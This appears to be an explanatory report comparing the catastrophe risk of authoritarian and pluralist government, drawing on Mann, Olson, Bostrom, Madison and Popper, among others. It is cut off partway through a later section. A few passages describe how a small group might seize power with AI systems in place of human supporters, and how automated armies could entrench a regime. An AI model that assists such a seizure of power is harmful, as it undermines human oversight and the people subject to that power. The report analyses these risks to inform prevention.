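# Authoritarian and Pluralist Government: Which Carries the Lower Risk of Catastrophe as States Grow More Powerful

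## What is being compared

Under authoritarian government, one leader or a small group makes the main decisions, and nobody outside the group can lawfully remove them. Under pluralist government, courts, legislatures, opposition parties and voters share power and can together stop or replace the people at the top. This report compares the risk of catastrophe under each as states grow more powerful.

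The question is hard because governments use largely the same means to rescue people and to harm them. To contain an epidemic, a government has to know who lives where, pay for hospitals, close roads and get people to stay at home, so it relies on a tax office, a population register, a police force and perhaps an army. A government that sets out to kill a minority also has to know who lives where, and it needs money, closed roads and officials who follow orders. More capable institutions make both easier. How they are used depends on who gives the orders and whether anyone can overrule them.

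### Capacity, despotic power and size

People who call a state powerful may mean that it gets things done, that its rulers answer to nobody, or that it is big. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished the first two. *Despotic power* is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrated despotic power with a "Red Queen" who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, provided the person is at hand. Chinese and Roman emperors had almost unlimited despotic power, but they had difficulty reaching subjects who stayed out of sight. Politicians in a modern democracy cannot execute their opponents, but officials can tax income at source (which no state could do before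 about 1850), call up stored information on any resident, and enforce a decision within the day almost anywhere.

Combining the two kinds of power gives four types of state. Mann offered them as ideal types, which real states only approach.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
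| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with literacy, coinage, standard weights, better roads and the telegraph, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend. Mann found non-despotic states as early as the Mesopotamian cities of the late fourth millennium BC. If he is right, rulers of every kind can expect to inherit greater capacity, but this does not by itself determine how freely they can use it.

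Mann thought that infrastructural and despotic power were somewhat connected. More infrastructural power means more binding rules, which make despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal or minority groups, more likely, even in democracies. A later article, *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, raises the possibility that states use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially in wartime, but notes that firms and civic groups can use the same channels to contest the state's actions. Despotism may also reduce a state's infrastructural power. In Mann's judgement, neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

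*State capacity*, the more common term in political science, means much the same as infrastructural power. Both refer to a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, whoever makes them.

A country's type of government is separate from the size of its population or territory. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey from the V-Dem research institute in Gothenburg, puts Singapore in the same class of autocracy as India, the world's most populous country. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but 74% of the world's people live in the autocracies.

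A fair comparison of regimes needs both the number of people killed and the share of the population killed. One bad decision can reach more people in a larger country. A policy that killed one American in a hundred would take more than three million lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* recounts that the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. A less murderous regime in a much larger country could still have a far higher death toll. Raw death counts therefore make big states look dangerous whatever their form of government. Shares of the population correct for that, but they can treat a disaster in a small country as equal to one that kills a hundred times as many people in a large one.

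### Autocracies and pluralist governments

An *autocracy* is a regime in which voters cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Autocracies vary a great deal in how they make decisions. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, and sorts them by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. The ruling party has this control in a dominant-party regime such as China's, the royal family in a monarchy such as Saudi Arabia's, and the officer corps in a military regime such as Argentina's between 1976 and 1983. In a *personalist* regime, such as Libya's under Qaddafi, one leader controls appointments and policy, unchecked by party, army or court.

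Geddes and colleagues count a regime led by a general as military if his fellow officers can restrain him and as personalist if they cannot. To decide, they ask, among other things, who controls the security apparatus and whether the general has had other officers killed or jailed. Many regimes are hybrids. Others are more unusual, such as South Africa before 1994, where leaders competed in elections but the law excluded most of the population from taking part. Party regimes were the most common kind for most of the period but fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, while the personalist share rose steadily until it rivalled theirs.

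For judging risk, the difference between these types is whether a leader faces *checks*, meaning people or bodies able to block, delay or reverse the leader's decisions. A party committee or a junta can be a check. Some autocrats have colleagues who can overrule them, and some elected leaders face very little resistance, so the distinction between concentrated and divided power does not exactly match the distinction between autocracy and democracy.

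*Pluralist government* is rule in which several independent bodies hold power, the law permits opposition and voters can remove their rulers. Elections alone are not enough, as the four classes used by Nord and colleagues show. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little freedom of speech and association, or too little fairness, for them to be meaningful. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, equality before the law, and "individual and minority rights" (Our World in Data, 2026). Liberal democracy is the closest match to pluralist government. Only 31 countries, with 7% of the world's population, now qualify. The United States dropped out of the class in 2025, a case of *democratic backsliding*, in which an elected government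 gradually weakens elections, courts, media and other checks.

Regimes differ by degree, and twenty-one countries lie so near the line between autocracy and democracy that measurement error could put them on the wrong side. Nord and colleagues therefore give a range of 74 to 95 for the number of democracies. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, who published the four-way typology in 2018, compared it with other datasets and found disagreement on 7% to 12% of country-years (one country in one year). Their typology is stricter than the others and more often classes a country with manipulated elections as an autocracy. A finding that "autocracies" do better or worse at something can depend partly on how countries are classified, especially when it rests on a few mixed regimes.

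### Catastrophe and lock-in

A *catastrophe* here means an event that kills millions of people or does lasting damage to a civilisation's prospects. Researchers who study such events often set a higher threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* deals with dangers on a global scale, including totalitarianism, nuclear war and biological weapons, and some researchers would require the death of a tenth of humanity. Thresholds that high would leave almost no historical cases to learn from, since governments have killed millions within their own borders without endangering the species. The lower threshold includes those cases, but what holds for a national disaster may not hold for a global one.

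The definition covers disasters that a government causes and those it fails to prevent, such as a famine that officials could have relieved or an epidemic they could have stopped. If it covered only disasters that governments cause, the comparison would favour whichever government did least.

Lasting damage need not involve mass death. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides the permanent loss of humanity's potential into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. The dystopia is a political outcome, and the usual candidate is a *totalitarian* regime (an autocracy that tries to control all of social life, not only politics) that never falls.

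*Lock-in* is the name for that kind of permanence, in which nobody inside or outside a regime can any longer change it or its values. This definition leaves out rulers who could change course but never will, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that they are often the central worry. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply. This definition covers such rulers, but it also includes cases where institutions keep changing a great deal and only the range of possible endings has narrowed. A middle sense seems most useful for comparing governments, in which a regime is locked in if those who want to change it cannot and those who could change it will not.

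Lock-in can be good. Two countries might gladly bind themselves permanently to a treaty that prevented war between them. Lock-in becomes a catastrophe when it makes something terrible permanent, or when it would prevent people from later correcting a mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

### Rare disasters and long horizons

Most comparisons of governments look at ordinary performance, such as growth, health or public order in a normal year, which can be a badly misleading guide to the risk of catastrophe. Two invented countries of equal size show why. In the first, power is divided, and quarrels and delay cause 20,000 deaths every decade. The second has a single unchecked ruler and is better run. In most decades it loses nobody, but each decade there is a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. Over the long run it averages 500,000 deaths a decade, twenty-five times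 as many as the first. An observer who watched both for fifty years would have a 77% chance of seeing no disaster, and in that case would reasonably conclude that the second country was safer.

The labels could equally be swapped. If divided governments were the ones that occasionally failed to stop a plague or an invasion, the same arithmetic would count against them.

Real death tolls are similarly concentrated. 80,000 Hours attributes tens of millions of deaths, and perhaps over 100 million, to the crimes of a few twentieth-century totalitarian regimes. The average toll for all autocracies therefore depends heavily on those few, and doesn't accurately describe either them or the far larger number of autocracies that did nothing comparable. One more or one fewer totalitarian regime of that kind would change the average substantially. Averaging has a different problem with extinction or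 lock-in, because a long-run average assumes that later decades with better results can make up for a bad one, and no such decades follow an irreversible loss.

Stability over ten years is a poor guide to safety over a hundred. Geddes and colleagues found that monarchies fell at a rate of about 2% a year and military regimes at about 13%. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 25% for a military regime. But the monarchy would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century, and it would more likely than not fall within 35 years. A regime's risk over a century therefore includes how it ends and what kind of government follows it. More than half of the autocratic breakdowns in the data led to another autocracy.

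A long-lasting regime is not necessarily a safe one. It can last because it crushes every dispute, and so look calm until its leader dies and his lieutenants fight over the succession. Pluralist governments look restless because they change their leaders often, but their rules for doing so may stay in place for generations. A bad regime that never ended would be perfectly stable and also a complete catastrophe.

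### Three positions and the questions that divide them

Those who favour strong central authority hold that a government that can decide quickly, keep order and stick to a plan will prevent more disasters than it causes. Those who favour divided power hold that any leader may turn out to be cruel or mistaken, and that the safest government is one in which other people can stop him. A third camp sees the danger in the state's powers themselves and would limit what the state can do, whoever runs it.

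They disagree about matters of fact as well as about values, and the factual disputes are ones on which evidence can bear:

- How much harm can one bad leader do, and how far do checks reduce it?
- Do rulers whom nobody dares contradict learn of their failures in time?
- Which governments are more likely to kill minorities among their own people?
- Which are more likely to start disastrous wars?
- Do autocracies cope better with sudden emergencies, and do they cope better with threats that build over decades?
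- How long does each kind of regime last, and how violent is its end?
- Does advanced technology change the answers? Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, describes how a small group might seize a government with AI systems in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the prospect that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could let a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time.

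## The case for strong central authority

People who favour strong central authority usually start by arguing that a cruel government, though terrible, is better than rival armed groups killing and robbing at will. Later writers added reasons to expect a secure ruler to look after his subjects. The newest argument is that someone may invent a weapon so cheap and so destructive that only a state with far greater powers than any has today could stop people from using it.

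### Order first

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. He argued that people without a common power over them live in a war of all against all, in which nobody bothers to farm, build or trade because anyone stronger can take the results. To escape this, they must all submit to a sovereign, which can be one man or an assembly. Hobbes wanted the sovereign's power to be unlimited, because anyone able to overrule the sovereign would himself be the sovereign, and undivided, because two bodies that each claim final authority can settle a serious quarrel only by fighting. He thought England had gone to war because people believed that king, Lords and Commons shared supreme power.

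According to *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021), Hobbes accepted that unlimited power might lead to evils such as the persecution of innocent people, but he judged them smaller than the alternative, a "perpetual war of every man against his neighbour". He also held that subjects need not obey when doing so would cost them their lives, but this exception gives a persecuted group the right to resist without giving it the means.

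Hobbes's case for an absolute ruler is strong if the only alternative is civil war, and it has more force where institutions are too weak to contain disputes. But divided power does not generally lead to civil war. Many countries now divide power among courts, legislatures and executives and have gone generations without one.

In *Political Order in Changing Societies*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1968) made the case for strong central authority in newly independent states. He argued that economic growth, schooling and the move to the cities bring new groups into politics faster than parties, courts and legislatures can develop to deal with their demands. People who get nothing through institutions take to the streets, and sooner or later the army steps in. Huntington called this condition *praetorianism* and used it to explain the coups and insurgencies in these states. Many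 American scholars of the time had instead expected growth, education and democracy to arrive together and strengthen one another. Huntington concluded that order has to come first and that elections held too early could bring down a fragile state.

In a foreword to the 2006 edition, Francis Fukuyama describes the policy that grew out of this, the "authoritarian transition", in which a modernising dictatorship first supplies order, law and growth, and democracy comes later. His examples are Park Chung-hee in South Korea, Chiang Ching-kuo in Taiwan, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Suharto in Indonesia. But these are successes, and to judge the policy we would also need to know how many dictators promised the same and delivered neither growth nor democracy. Suharto is also an awkward example for an argument about avoiding catastrophe, since he rose to power while the army and its allies were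 killing hundreds of thousands of suspected communists.

Huntington cared more about how much government a country had than about its form, and he considered the Soviet Union as politically developed as the United States and Britain. Fukuyama thinks the Soviet collapse exposed a weakness in this view. The Soviet system looked strong until it fell, yet many people within it, including some who reached the top of the party, did not believe it was legitimate. He also notes that coups and revolts were far more common between 1945 and 1968 than in the four decades that followed, which suggests that Huntington was describing a stage that new states go through. If so, Huntington's argument supports putting order first for a time in countries whose institutions are still weak, but gives established democracies no reason to change.

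### Why a ruler might look after his subjects

Hobbes's critics have long asked why an unchecked ruler should be any better than the bandits he replaces. The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, gave an answer that doesn't assume the ruler has any goodwill. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also fought off a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most of the people Feng taxed seem to have preferred him to the bandits.

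Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. His victims then stop producing. A "stationary bandit" who controls one territory does better by taking a regular share and leaving people enough to make work worthwhile. He also gains from preventing others from robbing or murdering his taxpayers, and from paying for public goods that raise output.

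How much an autocrat spends on public goods depends on his share of any rise in national income. If he collects a third, he will keep spending until his last dollar adds only three dollars to national income, which returns one dollar to him in tax. His subjects would be better off if he spent more, but they get far more than they would under anarchy. Olson called this kind of stake in national income an *encompassing interest*.

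The same arithmetic gives defenders of central authority a good argument against fragmented democracies. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it will keep pushing for favours until each extra dollar it wins costs the country about a hundred dollars. An autocrat who takes half of national income in tax would stop when an extra dollar for him cost the country two.

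But a broad democratic majority does better than either, because its members earn wages and profits as well as voting themselves benefits. In Olson's example, a majority earns three-fifths of national income in the market and transfers another fifth to itself. This gives it a four-fifths stake in national income, so it stops taking more when the last dollar it takes costs the country $1.25.

The autocrat's interest in his subjects also depends on his expecting to stay. A ruler who thinks he may fall within the year becomes a roving bandit again, because he gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. He can promise not to, but no judge can enforce the promise. An independent body can't guarantee an orderly succession either, because if it were strong enough to install the next ruler, it could also remove this one. Olson concluded that people can count on property and contract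 rights lasting across generations only in secure democracies, and that fast growth under a strong dictator lasts for one or two dictators at most. He makes a strong case that settled rule is better than anarchy, but he doesn't argue that autocracy is better than pluralist government.

Olson's model also covers only part of the risk of catastrophe. In it, a ruler has a motive to keep productive taxpayers alive, but a weaker one to protect people who pay little tax, and perhaps none to protect people he fears. Olson thought the main harms of autocrats came from their desire for military power, prestige and territory.

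In *The China Model* (2015), Daniel A. Bell, a political theorist who taught for many years in China, argues that a large country can choose its national leaders by examination and by their record in lower posts, while keeping elections for local government. In his view, an official who has run a county and then a province has given better evidence of ability than a candidate who has won a campaign. Because such an official doesn't face voters every few years, he can stick to plans that take decades to pay off and consider people who have no vote, such as future generations and foreigners. Bell presents this as an ideal that China falls well short of, and he treats corruption, a closed elite and doubtful legitimacy as lasting problems of such a system.

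A long record in office shows whether someone can administer a province, but it is weaker evidence of how he will behave once nobody can overrule him. The system is safer if the people who select a leader can also dismiss him. The party then acts as a check on him, and Bell's ideal differs noticeably from one-man rule.

### When emergencies might justify authoritarian measures

Mittiga applies Hobbes's concern with safety to states that normally respect rights. He uses "authoritarian" broadly to mean government that restricts rights, bypasses democratic procedures and concentrates power in the executive. Under this definition, an elected government can take authoritarian measures and still face the voters afterwards.

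Mittiga distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. *Foundational legitimacy* requires a government to keep its citizens safe, now and in future, by securing food, water and shelter, preventing avoidable disasters and repelling invaders. *Contingent legitimacy* requires it to use power in ways its people find acceptable, which today usually means through democracy and respect for rights. He argues that standards of acceptability have changed over the centuries while the need for safety has not, and that nobody can enjoy rights in a society that has collapsed. A government can meet both requirements in ordinary times, but he holds that safety comes first when it can't.

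He allows this only under certain conditions:

- Citizens face a serious and credible threat to their safety.
- Ordinary rights or procedures prevent the government from dealing with it, and the government relaxes them only as far as it must.
- The government is not itself the source of the threat.

By these conditions, Mittiga judges that Chile's government acted illegitimately in 2019 when it met protests over metro fares with martial law and curfews, because police violence had caused much of the danger and the government could have negotiated. He also suggests some plausible limits, adapted from writing on just war and political violence, which he doesn't present as a complete test. Governments should use such measures only when no other workable option remains at the speed or scale required. The measures should have a reasonable chance of success, go no further than the crisis demands,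 and apply only in areas relevant to it.

He thinks climate change is, or may soon become, an emergency of this kind. If nothing milder would work, a government might be justified in restricting meat, censoring climate disinformation, barring people with ties to polluting industries from office or overturning a referendum against a carbon tax. He describes the argument as a warning that people who don't want such measures to become legitimate should act early enough to make them unnecessary. He also denies that good climate policy is enough to make a fully authoritarian regime such as China's legitimate, at least while liberal democracy remains possible in some areas of life.

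Mittiga sets aside the question of whether authoritarian governments actually handle climate change better. If they do no better, his conditions of necessity and success fail. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, doesn't treat regime type as the main constraint on climate policy.

Another problem is who decides that an emergency exists. A leader who wants more power has an incentive to declare one, and Mittiga himself gives two examples. Germany's Weimar constitution had an emergency article that provided a legal route to Nazi rule, and the United States has been under a continuous state of emergency over terrorism since 2001. In the Roman Republic, he notes, the Senate regularly reviewed a dictator's powers and decided whether to renew them. His conditions are much safer in a state that has a similar body, independent of the leader, to enforce them.

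### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen in an emergency that no existing state could control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back once it is drawn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

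His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of humanity, that death toll is more than double those of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. The default condition has three features:

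- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

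His main example, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his example, anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government banned nuclear physics, students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. The government could then try to confiscate glass and batteries, but they are in every house.

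In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities are destroyed, governments respond with surveillance, police raids and on-the-spot executions of anyone caught with bomb-making materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build another bomb.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that energy was never what made bombs expensive. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion is worth about $50,000 at the wholesale price of electricity, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nielsen also argues that an easy catastrophe could be possible even though nature hasn't produced one, because chance has tried only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange matter, whereas someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. In his view, the crux of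 the debate is whether such "recipes for ruin" exist. Bostrom leaves the question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

Cheap weapons are only one of the four kinds of vulnerability he describes.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every state |
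| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each do slight harm that adds up to devastation | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that its users miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, provided nobody else rushes ahead |

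### Why deterrence fails

Threats of punishment work on people who care what happens to them. Most people do, which is why the nuclear powers have been able to deter one another so far. But members of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" would attack even if they were certain to be caught or killed. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If a few hundred of them each destroyed one city, civilisation would be in ruins, even if none of them cooperated.

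Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use cheap weapons of mass destruction would cut the risk from those weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, so the number of users needed to devastate civilisation might be one, a hundred or a hundred thousand. Halving the group prevents disaster only if that number lies between the group's new size and its old one. A halving covers about a third of one power of ten. If the uncertainty stretches over three to six powers of ten, a halving covers roughly 5% to 10% of the possibilities.

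Other measures have similar gaps. Censorship can't stop people from rediscovering an idea. Controlling materials works for plutonium, but it wouldn't work for a weapon made from something as common as glass. Halting all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which would itself be a catastrophe. Governments could speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, as Bostrom favours, but this only delays the danger if attack remains easier than defence.

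Bostrom concludes that general protection requires both preventive policing and global governance, which together would deal with most vulnerabilities. Policing would have to stop even people whom nothing can deter. Policing alone would not be enough, because governments cannot be trusted to restrain themselves in an arms race. Global governance would not be enough either unless it also covered individuals. If one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

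### What the remedy would look like

Bostrom's example is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that such a system could have other uses. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, everyone in the world could be watched continuously for less than 1% of world output.

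Bostrom doubts that governments could safely wait for a specific danger before building such a system. It would take years to set up, while a scientific paper followed by a blog post explaining how to misuse its findings might give only days or hours of warning. International agreement is even slower. The superpowers agreed on only limited disarmament, despite decades of fear of nuclear war and more than $10 trillion spent on nuclear arms worldwide. A state could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would create a ready-made tool for a future tyrant.

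Bostrom offers this as one reason to favour stronger policing and global governance. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and how strong the reason is depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also warns of serious dangers. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a vicious ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end for good, a danger that leads the economist Bryan Caplan to oppose world government. Even without one, stronger states might make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

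In a footnote relevant to Olson's stationary bandit, Bostrom argues that a ruler who killed a large part of his own population today would usually harm himself by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy. Automated police and robot workers could remove both restraints. Bostrom adds that a ruler with such machines might also have less reason to kill, since he would already be secure and rich.

The capacity Bostrom describes is infrastructural power in Mann's sense, so it need not be autocratic. He suggests surveillance that works only with permission from several independent bodies and shows officials only the information they need. The policing he has in mind is also limited to acts that nearly everyone condemns. But the hypothesis doesn't favour pluralism either, since one dominant superpower able to impose order on the rest of the world in an emergency would meet its requirements. Anyone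 who uses it to argue for autocracy must also show that pluralist governments could not build such a system in time or would not use it.

### The reply from history and from defensive technology

Critics of this remedy point out that states and their armies caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. By some estimates the Mongol conquests killed about a tenth of humanity, and in the twentieth century the Soviet and Chinese communist governments caused tens of millions of deaths among their own people. None of these rulers had surveillance like the kind Bostrom describes. A world state would end wars between countries, but its victims would have no foreign refuge and no foreign army to rescue them. To keep its position it would also seek exclusive control of the most dangerous weapons, and it would have to run an AI system that watched everybody.

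A government with the power to reduce a risk may also lack the will to do so. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the answer to an arms race becomes "trivial", because the governing body could forbid states to use the weapons. But governments already have the legal power to tax pollution, and many subsidise fossil fuels instead. Olson's account of lobbies helps to explain why, and the problem could be worse in a world state, where the cost of a favour to one group would be spread over billions of taxpayers who would hardly notice it. Rulers who want to stay in power might also suppress inventions that could enrich their rivals, including inventions that protect against catastrophe.

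Defensive technology is another way to reduce the risk. Mass surveillance might stop a terrorist from releasing a pathogen, but cheap vaccines and good protective equipment could make the release much less deadly. On this view, rapid progress in an open society can lower the risk by shortening the gap between a dangerous invention and the defence against it. If a hypothetical new weapon had a 5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one occurring before a defence arrived would be 40% if the defence took ten years and 23% if it took five.

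This part of the reply is weak where no defence could keep up with the danger. If thousands of people want to use a weapon and can make it at home, the yearly chance of catastrophe may be close to 100%, and cutting the period of danger from ten years to five would save almost nobody. Some weapons, perhaps including nuclear bombs, may never have an adequate defence. Faster progress could also bring more dangerous inventions each year. Nielsen notes that markets tend to undersupply safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it. Someone would have to fund the defences or tax the dangers, usually a government.

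The historical argument is also incomplete. States have done most of the killing on this scale partly because, until now, only states have had the means. Their record is good evidence of what a world government might do with its powers, but not of what a few thousand murderous individuals would do with weapons that individuals have never had.

Neither objection to the reply shows that everyone should wear a camera. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while, but they don't require an autocrat or a world government. The United States already requires institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess the staff who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet those people too.

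## The case for divided and contested power

Many people defend pluralist government because they believe everyone has a right to a say in who governs them. Pluralists also argue that it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Every system will sometimes put a cruel or foolish person in charge, so a country should judge its institutions largely by how much damage that person could do. In *Benevolent Dictatorship Is Never the Answer* (2014), Rachel Kleinfeld of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, replaces the question of who could rule best with the question of which system prevents the worst rule. She accepts that democracy is less efficient than dictatorship, but thinks it makes fewer enormous mistakes.

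### Many factions and rival offices

James Madison described two ways of limiting the damage while urging Americans to ratify their new constitution. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), he defined a *faction* as a minority or majority of citizens united by a passion or interest hostile to other people's rights or the good of the community. He argued that a government could get rid of factions only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests. Madison thought the first would do more harm than factions do and the second was impossible, so he looked for a way to control the effects of factions.

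Elections deal with a minority faction, because the majority can outvote it. A majority faction is more dangerous, since it can oppress people by lawful votes. Madison's remedy was a large republic. A bigger country contains more interests and religious sects, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for harming anyone. If it does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. If all interests are of equal size, two are enough to form a majority in a town with three, while eight would have to agree in a country with fifteen.

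Madison's other mechanism works inside the government. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he argued that each branch should be independent, and that its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others and no control over their pay. Officials also need legal powers to resist the other branches and a personal reason to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A legislator who wants to keep his own power will block a president who tries to take it, even if the legislator cares little about liberty. Dividing power between the federal government and the states adds a second layer of protection.

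Madison also considered relying on a hereditary or self-appointed ruler, independent of the factions, to protect the weak. He thought this protection would be precarious, because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn against everyone.

Madison based these arguments on human motives and offered little evidence for them. The argument about size also depended partly on slow communications. Liberal Currents' *The Case Against Dictatorship* points out that voters in California can now follow events in Washington almost as they happen. This helps them watch their representatives, but it also makes it easier for members of a hostile majority to find each other and organise. Neither mechanism protected enslaved Americans, who had no share in the power Madison wanted to divide.

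### Removing rulers without bloodshed

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) as a defence of democracy against totalitarian movements. He wanted to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, and he thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to start by asking who should rule. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, he divided states into two kinds according to whether their people can get rid of a government without bloodshed. A government that voters can dismiss has a strong incentive to keep them content.

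Pluralists can reply to Hobbes that elections settle who holds power, a question he feared rival authorities could settle only by fighting.

Popper and Madison disagree, however, about how far to divide power. Madison wanted so many interests that no majority could easily form. Popper preferred two large parties, because voters then know whom to blame. Under proportional representation, he argued, several parties share responsibility for what a coalition does, and nobody treats the loss of 5% or 10% of the vote as a guilty verdict. A leader who loses his majority can often stay in office by finding a small coalition partner. In a two-party system, a heavy defeat usually forces the losing party to change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that American voters also have trouble knowing whom to blame when different parties hold the presidency and Congress. Dividing power seems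 to involve a trade-off, since it limits what a bad government can do before the next election but makes it harder for voters to tell who deserves to lose.

Popper's test is also of little use in judging who takes over. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* raises the possibility that voters replace rulers who believe in democracy with rulers who don't. If the new rulers then stop holding fair elections, voters lose their peaceful method of removing them.

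### Finding and reversing mistakes

Popper believed that governments, like scientists, learn by trial and error. He favoured *piecemeal social engineering*, in which a government changes one institution at a time, watches the results and adjusts. A plan to remake a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which part caused what. It also requires so much central power that the planners tend to silence the critics who could have told them about the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Soviet collective farming, with its some 10 million deaths, as an example of such a plan. But when Popper wrote *The Open Society*, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, which suggests the distinction is easier to draw afterwards.

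Under pluralist government, journalists and opposition parties have a reason to expose a failed policy, and an election can then bring in people whose reputations don't depend on it. A policy that killed 100,000 people a year would kill 400,000 if voters ended it after four years, but 2.5 million if a ruler kept it for 25.

In Persuasion in 2022, Fukuyama blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's zero-Covid lockdowns on systems in which one man has staked his prestige on a policy and nobody can easily reverse it. Autocracies can change course, as China did when it abandoned zero-Covid that December after street protests, but it did so late and abruptly.

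Trial and error also works only for mistakes that a country can survive, such as a bungled school reform. Voters can't undo a nuclear war by dismissing the government afterwards, so pluralists have to rely on checks that work before an irreversible disaster happens.

### Small shocks and large ones

Taleb and Treverton (2015), in *The Calm Before the Storm*, argue that the everyday turmoil of pluralist politics makes a country safer. They call a country *fragile* if disorder harms it, and they think the harm grows faster than the shock, just as one ten-foot fall does more damage than ten one-foot falls. They argue that centralised government prevents many small troubles, such as local officials stealing public money, but makes national disasters more likely because one bad reform affects the whole country. They also think frequent changes of government relieve political pressure and give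 institutions practice in coping with change. In *Risk and Robustness* (2014), an interview with The Global Observatory, Taleb compares this to the stock market, where he thinks suppressing small movements can cause a crash.

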